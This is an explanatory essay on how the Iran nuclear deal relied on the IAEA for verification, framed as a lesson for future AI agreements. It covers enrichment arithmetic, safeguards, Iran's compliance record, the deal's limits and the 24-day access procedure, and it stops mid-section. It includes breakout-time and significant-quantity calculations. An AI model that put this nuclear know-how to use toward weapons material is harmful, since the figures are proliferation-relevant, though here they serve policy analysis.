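# The Iran nuclear deal's reliance on the IAEA for verification, and its bearing on agreements among AI powers

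## Nuclear inspections and Iran's record before the negotiations

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other participants lifted sanctions in return. The participants wrote the limits themselves but left the checking to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, which was not a party to the deal. The United States left in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, and by September 2026, after two rounds of military attacks on Iran, the inspectors had lost almost all access. Governments that wanted to limit advanced AI by agreement would also have to decide who checks compliance, and Iran's case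 is an unusually long record of what happens when states give that job to an outside body.

The record starts well before 2015, because the negotiators built on existing inspection rules and a decade of disputes over them.

### Enrichment and the significant quantity

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic weight) that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, and weapons need a much higher share. To raise the share, engineers convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it at high speed in centrifuges, which separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so engineers link many of them into cascades.

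The IAEA counts uranium below 20% as low enriched and uranium at 20% or above as high enriched. Weapons designers prefer about 90%. Nothing in the centrifuge changes at any of these lines. An operator who wants a higher level can feed enriched gas back through the machines, or re-pipe the cascades, and keep going. The arithmetic also favours anyone who starts from reactor fuel:

| Enrichment level | Other uranium left per kg of uranium-235 | Uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 |
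|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 142 kg | 3,570 kg |
| 3.67% (the 2015 deal's limit) | 26 kg | 681 kg |
| 20% | 4 kg | 125 kg |
| 60% | 0.67 kg | 42 kg |
| 90% | 0.11 kg | 28 kg |

A plant that has enriched uranium to 3.67% has already removed more than four fifths of the unwanted uranium-238, and at 20% it has removed about 97%. The effort required is not exactly proportional to the amount removed, but most of the work of making weapons uranium is still in the early stages, which a fuel producer has to complete anyway. A working enrichment plant is therefore weak evidence of its owner's purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which Iran has renounced nuclear weapons, also protects its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Iran has always said that it enriches uranium for fuel.

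The last column of the table uses 25 kg because that is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022 defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material with which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The figure is 75 kg of uranium-235 for low enriched uranium and 8 kg for plutonium. Uranium enriched to 60% is three fifths uranium-235, so about 42 kg of it contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The same uranium weighs about 62 kg as hexafluoride gas, because of the fluorine. Published figures use both weights, and a reader who mistakes the gas weight for the uranium weight will overstate the amount of uranium by nearly half.

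Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a bomb can be made with less material than the significant quantity, which many writers mistakenly call the minimum, and that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. The number is partly a planning device. The IAEA aims to inspect often enough that nobody can divert one significant quantity between visits, so halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the inspections. Because the IAEA is short of money, the figure is a political matter among its member states.

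In planning inspections, the IAEA also considers how long a state would need to make the finished metal parts for a weapon. It estimates one to three weeks starting from pure compounds of high enriched uranium, and three to twelve months starting from low enriched uranium. Both estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else.

### What inspectors may see

Iran's basic obligations come from the safeguards agreement it concluded with the IAEA in 1974 under the NPT. Iran must declare all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and the IAEA checks the declarations. Much of this checking is accounting. A plant starts a period with a measured stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a physical count. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". Suppose the records show 1,100 kg and the count finds 1,097 kg.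 If the measurements have a standard error of 2 kg, the 3 kg gap could easily be measurement error, and inspectors cannot tell from it whether any material was taken. Someone diverting material carefully would try to keep each gap that small, so the IAEA also tracks how the gaps add up over time.

Inspectors cannot measure every container, so the IAEA calculates a sample size, n, with the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/D)). N is the number of containers, D is the smallest number a diverter would have to empty to obtain the target amount, and β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. For example, if a facility has 100 cylinders with 5 kg of uranium-235 each, a diverter who wants 25 kg must empty five of them. To keep the chance of missing all five to 10%, inspectors must measure 37 cylinders. A diverter could instead take a little from every cylinder, leaving smaller shortfalls that a crude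 measurement could miss. Inspectors therefore divide their sample between quick, crude measurements and slow, precise ones.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on "containment and surveillance", which means seals on containers and equipment and cameras in key rooms. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a cylinder since its contents were last measured, so that measurement still holds. Inspectors call the unbroken chain of such evidence "continuity of knowledge". If a camera stops recording or someone cuts a seal, the chain breaks, and the IAEA can no longer rely on the old measurements and must measure again. New measurements may not be enough to reconstruct what happened during the gap, for example if a state built and moved centrifuges while nobody was watching.

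These measures work for sites that the state has declared. The safeguards agreement also legally covers undeclared material, but the IAEA concedes that it has few tools for finding any. The agreement does not subject uranium mines to inspection, and it gives inspectors little authority over workshops that make centrifuge parts, since these hold no nuclear material. The same limit applies to weapons research. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, said in 2005 that the agency had no mandate to look for "every computer study on weaponization". The Director General can request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but the request may need the approval of the IAEA's governing board. According to the US Congressional Research Service's report *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), IAEA member states disagree about how far the agency's rights extend at sites that may hold no nuclear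 material.

Modified Code 3.1, a clause in the technical arrangements attached to a safeguards agreement, sets when a state must give the IAEA the design of a new facility. The old version required the design 180 days before the state brought in nuclear material, by which time a plant could be nearly complete. The 1992 version requires it as soon as the state decides to build, so inspectors can watch construction, compare the building with its drawings and plan where to put their instruments. The rule still depends on the state to report its decision, and it doesn't help inspectors find a plant the state conceals. Its practical value is legal, because a state can no longer claim that an unfinished plant was not yet reportable.

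The Additional Protocol is the most far-reaching safeguards instrument. The IAEA's Board approved the model text in 1997, after the IAEA learned of undeclared nuclear material and activities in two states that already had safeguards agreements. A state that adopts it must report on its whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture of certain equipment. According to the IAEA, inspectors gain short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site, and "complementary" access elsewhere to resolve questions about undeclared material. They can wipe surfaces with clean cloths at a location they select and send the cloths to laboratories that analyse single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The IAEA will conclude that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use only if the state has both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol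 in force.

The protocol still does not give inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time, nor does it make the IAEA an investigator of weapons design. It is also voluntary. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 states had both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force at the end of 2024, and 47 had only a safeguards agreement. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but has never ratified it.

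### From a finding to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors cannot punish a breach. Under the agency's Statute, they report non-compliance to the Director General, who reports it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can then impose sanctions and make demands that bind every UN member, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

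Inspectors therefore supply the evidence, and the governments on the IAEA's Board decide whether to call it non-compliance. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, but delayed reporting the case to the Security Council to give Iran more time. It voted to report Iran to the Council in February 2006, by 27 to 3 with 5 abstentions. In 2009 it described Iran's silence about a new enrichment plant as "inconsistent with" its obligations but made no formal finding of non-compliance. The Board's decisions reflect what its members were willing to do more closely than what the inspectors knew.

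### Iran's record, 2002 to 2012

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced at a press conference that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities. One was an enrichment plant at Natanz. Another was at Arak, where Iran went on to build a reactor whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, former US officials have since said that Washington already knew of at least some of this.

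ElBaradei led a visit to Natanz in February 2003. His first special report, in June, described undeclared imports and processing of uranium. In August the inspectors reported traces of enriched uranium on centrifuges at Natanz, though Iran had told them it had not yet brought nuclear material there. Adler, who covered the agency for Agence France-Presse, writes in his history *Iran and the IAEA* that the covert work lasted 18 years. By November the list of undeclared activities included testing centrifuges with uranium gas, enriching uranium by laser, and separating plutonium from uranium that Iran had irradiated in a research reactor in Tehran. ElBaradei angered Washington by adding that he had no evidence of a weapons programme.

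In August 2002 the old version of Code 3.1 still applied to Iran, which accepted the modified version only in February 2003. If no nuclear material was yet due at Natanz, the unfinished building may not have been a violation. The breaches that the Board later cited concerned unreported nuclear material and the places where Iran had processed and stored it.

Britain, France and Germany wanted to keep the case away from the Security Council, partly because they feared that it would end in war, as it had in Iraq. Their foreign ministers flew to Tehran in October 2003, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, answer the IAEA's questions and apply the Additional Protocol before ratification. For about two years the inspectors had wider access than the safeguards agreement alone provided, including visits to sites with no declared nuclear material. The suspension was always partial, and Iran resumed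 uranium conversion in August 2005. Two days after the Board's vote of February 2006, Iran announced that it would stop applying the protocol.

The referral gave the IAEA's demands legal force. The Board had been asking Iran to take steps, such as halting enrichment, that no existing obligation required. The Security Council made the halt compulsory in 2006 and by 2010 had adopted six resolutions, four of them with sanctions. Iran kept enriching, and went from no running centrifuges when the investigation began to 3,772 by August 2010. It continued to account for its declared material, but inspectors saw less because it closed off places that the protocol had opened. In March 2007 it also announced that it was going back to the old Code 3.1. The IAEA replied that a state cannot drop such a clause on its own, though its legal adviser doubted that withholding the designs was in itself a breach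 of the safeguards agreement.

The consequences of that dispute became clear in September 2009, when the United States and its allies disclosed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had not told the IAEA about it before that month. Iran argued that under the old rule it owed no notice until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. This defence holds only if Iran decided to build the plant after March 2007 and was entitled to change the rule by itself. The inspectors asked when Iran had made the decision, and six years later they still did not have all the information they wanted.

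Relations then worsened. In 2010 Iran barred two inspectors, and the IAEA reported broken seals on nuclear material at Natanz. In 2012 Iran refused access to Parchin, a military base that the IAEA wanted to examine for signs of past weapons work.

Exiles or foreign governments, rather than routine inspectors, exposed Natanz, Arak and Fordow. This counts only partly against routine inspection, because inspectors go to declared sites and nobody has shown that Iran diverted declared material under inspection in these years. After a tip led inspectors to Natanz, their swab samples provided evidence of breaches within months. The IAEA also lists other governments' intelligence and commercial satellite images among its sources. But an inspectorate that depends on tips knows only about sites that someone has noticed, and the three exposed sites don't show how many others there were.

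The 2015 negotiators knew this history. They wanted Iran to resume applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and they wanted a deadline for resolving any future dispute over an undeclared site.

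## 2013–2015: states negotiate the limits and ask the IAEA to verify them

China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had negotiated with Iran on and off since 2006 without reaching a deal. In March 2013 American and Iranian officials began to meet secretly in Oman. In June Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president. He had been Iran's chief nuclear negotiator from 2003 to 2005, when Iran partly suspended enrichment, and had campaigned on a promise to engage with other governments over the programme. On 24 November 2013, in Geneva, Iran and the six powers agreed on the Joint Plan of Action, which froze parts of the programme for six months while they worked on a lasting deal. They extended it twice. They announced the main parameters of the lasting deal in Lausanne on 2 April 2015 and concluded the JCPOA in Vienna on 14 July.

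### The interim agreement

Under the Joint Plan, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%. It kept half of its 20% enriched uranium as oxide for research-reactor fuel and agreed to dilute the rest. It also agreed not to start its idle centrifuges or operate the Arak reactor. In return, the United States and the EU suspended some sanctions and let Iran recover part of its oil income held abroad.

A Joint Commission of Iran and the powers would oversee the agreement, "with the IAEA responsible for verification of nuclear-related measures", according to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*. The IAEA was not a party to the plan.

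The deal let inspectors visit Natanz and Fordow every day, up from about once a week, according to Rajiv (2015), in *JCPOA and the IAEA*. It also gave them "managed" access, in which the host may shield sensitive equipment from view, to uranium mines and to the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges. Iran's safeguards agreement barely covered those places. The workshops matter because every centrifuge needs a rotor, so a complete count of rotors shows the maximum number of centrifuges Iran could set up at a hidden site.

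The extra work cost about €1 million a month, which the IAEA raised from its member states. Hibbs and Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, put the earlier cost of safeguards in Iran at about €12 million a year, more than for any other state except Japan. The IAEA reported monthly, sometimes unfavorably. In June 2014, for example, it noted that Iran had not yet begun to turn its new low enriched uranium into oxide, which it had agreed to do once the conversion line was ready. In August 2015, Hibbs and Persbo wrote that Iran had duly carried out its obligations under the plan.

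This record made a larger role for the IAEA credible, since its inspectors were already doing much of the daily work that a permanent deal would require. The IAEA also took part in the drafting. Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei as Director General, told reporters that the agency was working with both sides to make the deal "technically sound" and was ready to implement it when asked (Amano (2015), in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Remarks to Media in Vienna*). Negotiators could therefore find out whether a limit was measurable before they set it.

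It was a fairly easy test, though, because both sides wanted the talks to continue and nearly all the work took place at sites Iran had declared. A second IAEA effort in the same months went much worse. In November 2013 the agency and Iran signed a Framework for Cooperation, under which Iran eventually accepted 18 practical measures. Iran completed all 15 measures concerning its declared programme by the end of 2014, but by July 2015 it had completed only one of the three concerning possible weapons work.

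### Breakout time and the limits

The American negotiators organised their demands around "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. David Albright, a physicist who follows nuclear programmes, estimated that the Joint Plan's dilution of the 20% stock would lengthen breakout time from 1–1.6 months to 1.9–2.2 months. By early 2015 US officials put it at two to three months, and they wanted to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years.

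A rough calculation shows where the year comes from. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, delivers a little less than one a year. To make 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90%, a plant needs about 5,400 units if it starts from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 if it starts from uranium at 3.67%. According to IAEA figures collected by Rajiv, in May 2015 Iran was feeding uranium into 9,156 IR-1s at Natanz and held 8,715 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 5%. The deal allowed 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67%. That much hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium, less than a third of what Iran would need to make the 25 kg, so it would have to start mostly from natural uranium.

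| Case | IR-1 centrifuges | Enriched stock (gas weight) | Work needed (units) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 9,156 | 8,715 kg | 1,500 | about 2 months |
| Fewer centrifuges, old stock | 5,060 | 8,715 kg | 1,500 | about 4 months |
| The deal's limits | 5,060 | 300 kg | 4,400 | about 12 months |

The table is based on 0.9 units per centrifuge per year and counts the old stock as 3.67% uranium. It leaves out the time Iran would lose re-piping its cascades and the time it could save by reinstalling stored machines. Even with these simplifications, the middle row shows that cutting the centrifuges without cutting the stockpile would have added only about two months. The stockpile is also the easier of the two to rebuild.

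Breakout time does not include the time Iran would need to build a weapon from the material, or account for a secret plant. It is also useful only if other governments learn of the breakout early, because they need time to agree on what the inspectors found and then to act. The deal's dispute procedure could take 35 days, and the Security Council had another 30 before the old UN sanctions returned. If detection took six months, a year's breakout time would leave about four months after these steps for sanctions or anything else to work. The negotiators therefore wanted daily visits and instruments that measured continuously.

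The main limits were these:

- **Natanz.** Iran would run no more than 5,060 IR-1s for ten years, and this would be its only enrichment site for 15. In May 2015 it had 16,428 centrifuges installed in the main plant there. It would put the surplus in storage under IAEA monitoring.
- **Enrichment level and stockpile.** For 15 years Iran would not enrich above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of hexafluoride at that level, or the equivalent in other forms. It would sell or dilute the rest, a cut of about 97%.
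- **Fordow.** For 15 years Iran would enrich no uranium there and keep no nuclear material on the site. It could leave 1,044 of its 2,710 IR-1s in place, some of them to make stable isotopes in a partnership with Russia.
- **Arak.** Iran would fill the reactor vessel with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a new design. In the agreed concept, the fuel would hold about 850 g of plutonium-239 after a cycle of some 250 days, against the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium. Iran would send the spent fuel abroad for the reactor's lifetime and would not reprocess spent fuel for 15 years.

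Nearly everything on this list is a number or a physical condition that an inspector can check. The deal also banned work on weapons design, including computer models of nuclear explosions, with no end date. The deal specified no inspection method for that ban, and it is hard to imagine one that would reliably find a computer model.

### How long the measures would last

| Term | What Iran accepted | What the IAEA could do |
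|---|---|---|
| 10 years | The cap of 5,060 IR-1s; uranium tests on only four advanced centrifuge types | Verify that test cascades remix their output, so that no enriched uranium accumulates |
| 15 years | The limits on enrichment level, stockpile, Fordow and reprocessing | Visit Natanz and Fordow daily; monitor stored centrifuges continuously; use online enrichment monitors and electronic seals; invoke the procedure for disputed access |
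| 20 years | Declaration of all centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, and of the machines that make them | Count and number the parts; keep seals and cameras on the machines |
| 25 years | Declaration of all uranium ore concentrate | Follow the concentrate from the mill, or from import, to the conversion plant |
| No end date | The safeguards agreement; modified Code 3.1 | Carry out ordinary inspections; receive designs as soon as Iran decides to build |

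The measures at the start of the fuel cycle were set to last longest. After the cap on centrifuges expired, a secret enrichment plant would still need uranium and rotors, and the IAEA would still be counting both.

The Additional Protocol does not fit into any one row. Iran agreed to apply it provisionally from the start and to "seek" ratification after eight years, but did not commit to a date for bringing it into force. Hibbs and Persbo report from Iranian sources that Tehran wanted to withhold ratification as leverage against US lawmakers who might later refuse to lift sanctions. The six powers accepted the risk because they expected trade and sanctions relief to keep Iran interested. If the deal ended before ratification, Iran could stop applying the protocol.

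Most terms in the table ran from Implementation Day, which fell in January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps. But the Security Council's resolution ran from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, and would lapse after ten years. The Council would therefore give up its sanctions and its formal request to the IAEA while inspectors still had five, ten or 15 years of work ahead.

### The request to the IAEA

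The JCPOA is not a treaty. Its participants called the commitments on both sides "voluntary measures" and wrote in the preamble that the IAEA "will be requested to monitor and verify the voluntary nuclear-related measures". The UN Security Council made that request six days later in *Resolution 2231* (2015). In paragraph 3 it asked the Director General to carry out "the necessary verification and monitoring" for as long as Iran's commitments lasted. In paragraph 4 it asked him to give regular updates to the Board of Governors and, as appropriate, to the Council, and to report at any time if he had "reasonable grounds to believe there is an issue of concern" directly affecting the commitments.

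The Security Council deliberately used stronger wording for sanctions than for the deal itself. To end the old sanctions and arrange for their possible return, it wrote "decides, acting under Article 41", the article of the UN Charter that lets it impose binding measures without using force. It only "endorses" the deal and "urges" its implementation. Iran would therefore break a political commitment by holding a 400 kg stockpile, but it would break a treaty if it diverted even one cylinder from declared stock.

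The IAEA could, at least formally, have declined the new verification tasks. Hibbs and Persbo explain that it was not a party to the deal and acted on its own legal authority. Its Board had to approve the tasks, and did so in late August 2015. Member states would pay for them through voluntary contributions. The inspectors' rights under the safeguards agreement existed before the deal and would survive it, but daily visits to Natanz and the count of rotors depended on Iran's continued consent to the deal.

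The participants also denied that they were setting an example. The preamble and paragraph 27 of the resolution state that the provisions should not be considered as "setting precedents for any other state". According to Hibbs and Persbo, this reflected many IAEA members' worry that inspectors would start to ask the same of them. Some Western officials hoped inspectors would do so.

### Who decided what

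The states wrote the limits, and the IAEA checked whether Iran kept to them. Questions of interpretation went to the Joint Commission, where Iran, each of the six powers and the EU had one seat and the IAEA had none.

For example, the IAEA could weigh Iran's uranium, but the parties to the deal had to decide what counted towards the 300 kg limit. Uranium in finished fuel made in Iran would not count if it could not easily be turned back into gas. A technical working group of the Commission would write the criteria and approve each type of fuel, and the inspectors would then check that the factory followed the approved process. Iran also needed the Commission's approval to build a prototype of a new centrifuge, export enrichment equipment, or use certain explosive systems for non-nuclear purposes.

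The IAEA's findings had direct legal effect on the lifting of sanctions. When the Director General reported that Iran had completed its first steps, the Security Council's earlier resolutions would end, and the EU and the United States would lift their own sanctions the same day. An IAEA finding that Iran was in breach had no comparable effect. A participant that believed Iran was in breach could take the matter to the Commission, then to foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board whose opinion was not binding. If still dissatisfied, it could stop performing its own commitments or notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The inspectors' reports could inform that decision, but neither step required an IAEA finding. Iran had the same right to stop performing its commitments.

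### The nationality of inspectors

Iran agreed to raise the number of inspectors it accepted to between 130 and 150 within nine months. It would "generally allow" inspectors from countries that had diplomatic relations with it, "consistent with its laws and regulations". The United States has had no diplomatic relations with Iran since 1980, so the rule in effect excluded Americans.

It was probably an improvement for other Westerners. Hibbs and Persbo write that Iran had until then used visas to keep out experts from several mostly Western countries, which supplied the largest share of the IAEA's inspectors. States normally have some say over who inspects them. But the government with the most at stake had no citizens among the inspectors in Iran and had to rely on the IAEA's reports and its own intelligence.

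### Past weapons work and Parchin

The negotiators dealt separately with Iran's past nuclear activities. In November 2011 the IAEA had listed 12 areas in which it had information about possible work on a nuclear weapon, including detonators and a missile warhead. On the day the deal was concluded, Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed the IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015). Iran would provide written explanations by 15 August, and the IAEA would send its questions by 15 September. All activities under the road-map would end by 15 October, and Amano would deliver a final assessment by 15 December.

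In the JCPOA, the six powers promised to follow the assessment with a Board resolution "with a view to closing the issue", five months before Amano delivered his findings. Hibbs and Persbo saw at the time that the IAEA's credibility would suffer if it appeared to have softened its conclusions to suit the powers and Iran, but that a frank report might lead Iran to walk away.

In the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), Amano concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive device. Iran denied that any such programme had existed. He also concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete. The work had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific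 studies" and the acquisition of some relevant skills, according to the passages in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, and there were no credible signs of it after 2009.

The IAEA had information that kilograms of uranium metal had been available to the weapons project, but material accounting could neither confirm this nor rule it out. In 2011 inspectors found a possible gap of several kilograms in the records of a Tehran laboratory. They reassessed the gap in 2014 and judged it to be within the measurement uncertainty.

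The most bitter dispute was over Parchin, the military base that Iran had closed to inspectors in 2012. Governments had told the IAEA that in 2000 Iran installed a large steel chamber there, built to contain the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosive, and put up a building around it. After the IAEA first asked for access, satellite images showed Iran refurbishing the building, demolishing five others nearby and scraping the ground over a wide area.

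The road-map left Parchin to a separate arrangement, which the IAEA kept confidential. Members of the US Congress objected that they were judging a deal without seeing one of its most sensitive parts. Amano (2015) answered in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano’s Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators* that he had a legal obligation to protect such documents. It later emerged that Iranian staff, not inspectors, would take the swabs while the IAEA monitored them. Critics saw this as letting a suspect collect the evidence. The IAEA replied in its assessment that it had made sure the samples came from the right place and kept an unbroken chain of custody.

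Amano visited the building on 20 September 2015 and saw no chamber, only signs of recent refurbishment. Iran had claimed that the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives. The laboratories found no trace of explosives or their ingredients that would support this claim. They did find two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account and that Iran's building work since 2012 had "seriously undermined" verification.

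The contested swabs still produced evidence against Iran, which counts somewhat in favour of the procedure. The three and a half years between the first request and the visit probably did more damage than the dispute over who took the swabs. The method might work less well where the IAEA lacks satellite images of the site and doesn't know which building to swab.

The Board adopted its resolution on 15 December. A few weeks before the assessment, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA had said that the agency could now close the dossier "once and for all" (Tasnim's *IAEA Can Close ‘Past, Present Issues’ over Iran’s Nuclear Case Forever* (2015)). Critics thought the Board had closed it too early. According to Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work*, the IAEA had merely repeated its 2011 evidence on most of the 12 issues. The assessment partly supports this, since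 the IAEA had received nothing new on procurement, preparations for a test or the warhead's firing system. Iran had also refused to discuss some of its explosives modelling, saying it was for conventional weapons.

Rajiv argues that an incomplete history matters for checking present limits, because the IAEA can't confirm that there are no secret activities without understanding the whole picture. According to press reports he cites, the Obama administration thought it could verify the deal without an Iranian confession. Both points have some merit. Inspectors can count centrifuges at Natanz without a confession, but they can search for hidden work more effectively if they know which people and workshops took part last time. The Board could close its agenda item without ending the IAEA's right, under the safeguards agreement, to ask about undeclared material.

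### Why the states chose the IAEA

The United States and its partners could in principle have demanded inspectors of their own. The most obvious obstacle was Iran, which would not even promise to admit Americans working for the IAEA. Inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, but Iran had not been defeated, and Hibbs and Persbo point out that the talks with Iran started from its rights under the NPT and its existing safeguards agreement.

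The IAEA was also already working in Iran. Hibbs and Persbo write that, apart from the questions about past weapons work and some new monitoring tasks, it had previously done nearly everything the deal required, in Iran or elsewhere. A new inspectorate would have had to build from scratch the knowledge of Iran's programme that the agency had gained since 2003. At about €1 million a month, using the IAEA was good value.

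Iran had its own reasons to prefer the IAEA. The agency works under confidentiality rules, while an inspector employed by a rival government would report to that government. The deal's participants also told the agency to take every precaution to protect industrial and other secrets. Iran wanted to eventually become an ordinary member of the NPT, and only the IAEA could certify it as one. If the agency reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, the EU and the United States would bring forward the next round of sanctions relief.

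These reasons explain the choice, but they do less to show that it was safe. The inspectors depended on Iran's cooperation, and Hibbs and Persbo expected some secret violations to be discovered only through intelligence, which the powers continued to gather themselves. They also warned that Iran might test the powers by refusing access on minor points, and that refusals would grow if nobody responded. To address this at undeclared sites, the negotiators agreed on a procedure meant to end any access dispute within 24 days.

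## 2015: the 24-day procedure for access to undeclared sites

The deal's first annex sets out the 24-day procedure in Section Q, five paragraphs on access to places that Iran had not declared.

American officials had led people to expect more. In April 2015 the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, said he expected inspectors to have "anywhere, anytime access". By July the secretary of state, John Kerry, was saying that the negotiators had never discussed it, and other officials said only a military occupation could deliver it. Hibbs and Persbo, who collected these statements, agreed with the point about occupation. On the day of the deal, President Obama promised access "where necessary, when necessary" and called the arrangement permanent. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, compared the promise with the text. They found that inspectors would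 have a right to access within 24 days if five participants voted for it, and that this right would expire after 15 years.

### From a suspicion to a visit

The procedure has five steps:

1. The IAEA suspects undeclared nuclear material, or activity that breaks the deal, at an undeclared place. It tells Iran the basis for its concern and asks for clarification.
2. If Iran's answer does not resolve the concern, the IAEA may request access. It gives its reasons in writing and makes the relevant information available.
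3. Iran may propose another way to settle the matter, which the IAEA must consider promptly. They have 14 days from the request to agree on a visit or an alternative.
4. If they fail, the members of the Joint Commission have seven days to consult with Iran and, if there is still no agreement, to advise on the "necessary means".
5. Iran has three days to carry out those means.

The 24 days are the sum of 14, seven and three, and they start with the request for access in step 2. They don't include the time Iran takes to answer the first questions, on which the negotiators set no limit. Alterman, in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites*, notes that a silence of ten years would break Iran's promise to carry out the deal in good faith, but that shorter delays might not. Fradkin and Libby, in *Iran Inspections in 24 Days?*, predicted that Iran could delay inspectors for three months or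 more, for example by saying that it needed time to gather experts. But NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that defended the deal, pointed out that the Commission could decide on its first day, which would cut the 24 days to 18.

The Commission could also recommend something other than a visit. Its members would only "advise", which Hibbs and Persbo took to mean that the powers would not decide what Iran must do, but NIAC called the Commission's decisions binding. Iran promised to implement the advice within three days, so a refusal would have broken the deal under either reading.

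Restoring sanctions after a refusal would take longer. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2015) counted Iran as non-compliant from day 25. The United States could then reimpose its own sanctions, but restoring UN sanctions required going through the deal's general dispute process. If the IAEA requested access on 1 March and every step took its full time, Iran would have to comply by 25 March, the dispute process would end on 29 April, and UN sanctions would return on 29 May, 89 days after the request. The Tower, citing the former US official William Tobey, put the delay at 85 days and described how Iran might exploit it by refusing access until about day 70 and then inviting the inspectors in. The other governments would then have to choose between a late visit and the end of the deal.

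A government didn't have to go through these steps in order. Alterman found nothing in the deal that required a government to finish the access procedure before opening a dispute. If it opened one on 1 March, UN sanctions could return by 5 May.

### Counting the votes

The Joint Commission normally decides by consensus, which gives Iran a veto. In access disputes, however, five affirmative votes are enough if there is no consensus, according to *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Each participant has one vote and there is no quorum, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. Any participant can call a meeting, which must take place within three days.

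The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had exactly the five votes needed for an inspection, so Iran, Russia and China could not block one that all five supported. But any one of the five could stop an inspection unless Russia or China supported it. Some American critics feared that European governments would put their companies' trade with Iran first. Alterman concluded that a government seeking an inspection would have to bargain for the other votes, and that if it failed, the deal offered it little except a way to leave.

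The United States left the deal in May 2018. The table shows how the count changes, as a matter of arithmetic from the text:

| Situation | Participants | Votes needed | Western votes | Could Iran, Russia and China block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until May 2018 | 8 | 5 | 5 | No |
| After May 2018, as written | 7 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| After May 2018, if a simple majority were enough | 7 | 4 | 4 | No |

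The United States had pushed hardest for inspections, but by leaving the deal it gave up its vote on whether to order them. The deal requires the votes of "5 or more of its 8 members", and neither annex has a rule for lowering the number if a member leaves. On a plain reading, the Europeans would have needed Russia or China. A lawyer could argue that the negotiators only wanted a majority, which is four out of seven. The Commission's work is confidential, and no public ruling seems to exist. In September 2020 the remaining participants confirmed that the United States was no longer one of them, according to the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Joint statement of Joint Commission of JCPOA*, but they were responding to an American attempt to restore UN sanctions.

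### What Iran could remove in 24 days

Critics and defenders agreed on more of the physics than their public arguments suggest. Uranium leaves particles that are very hard to clean up. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the example of the Kalaye Electric Company, a centrifuge research site. In 2003 Iran had more than six months to clean the site before inspectors took samples, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. A conversion or enrichment plant is also far too big to dismantle in 24 days.

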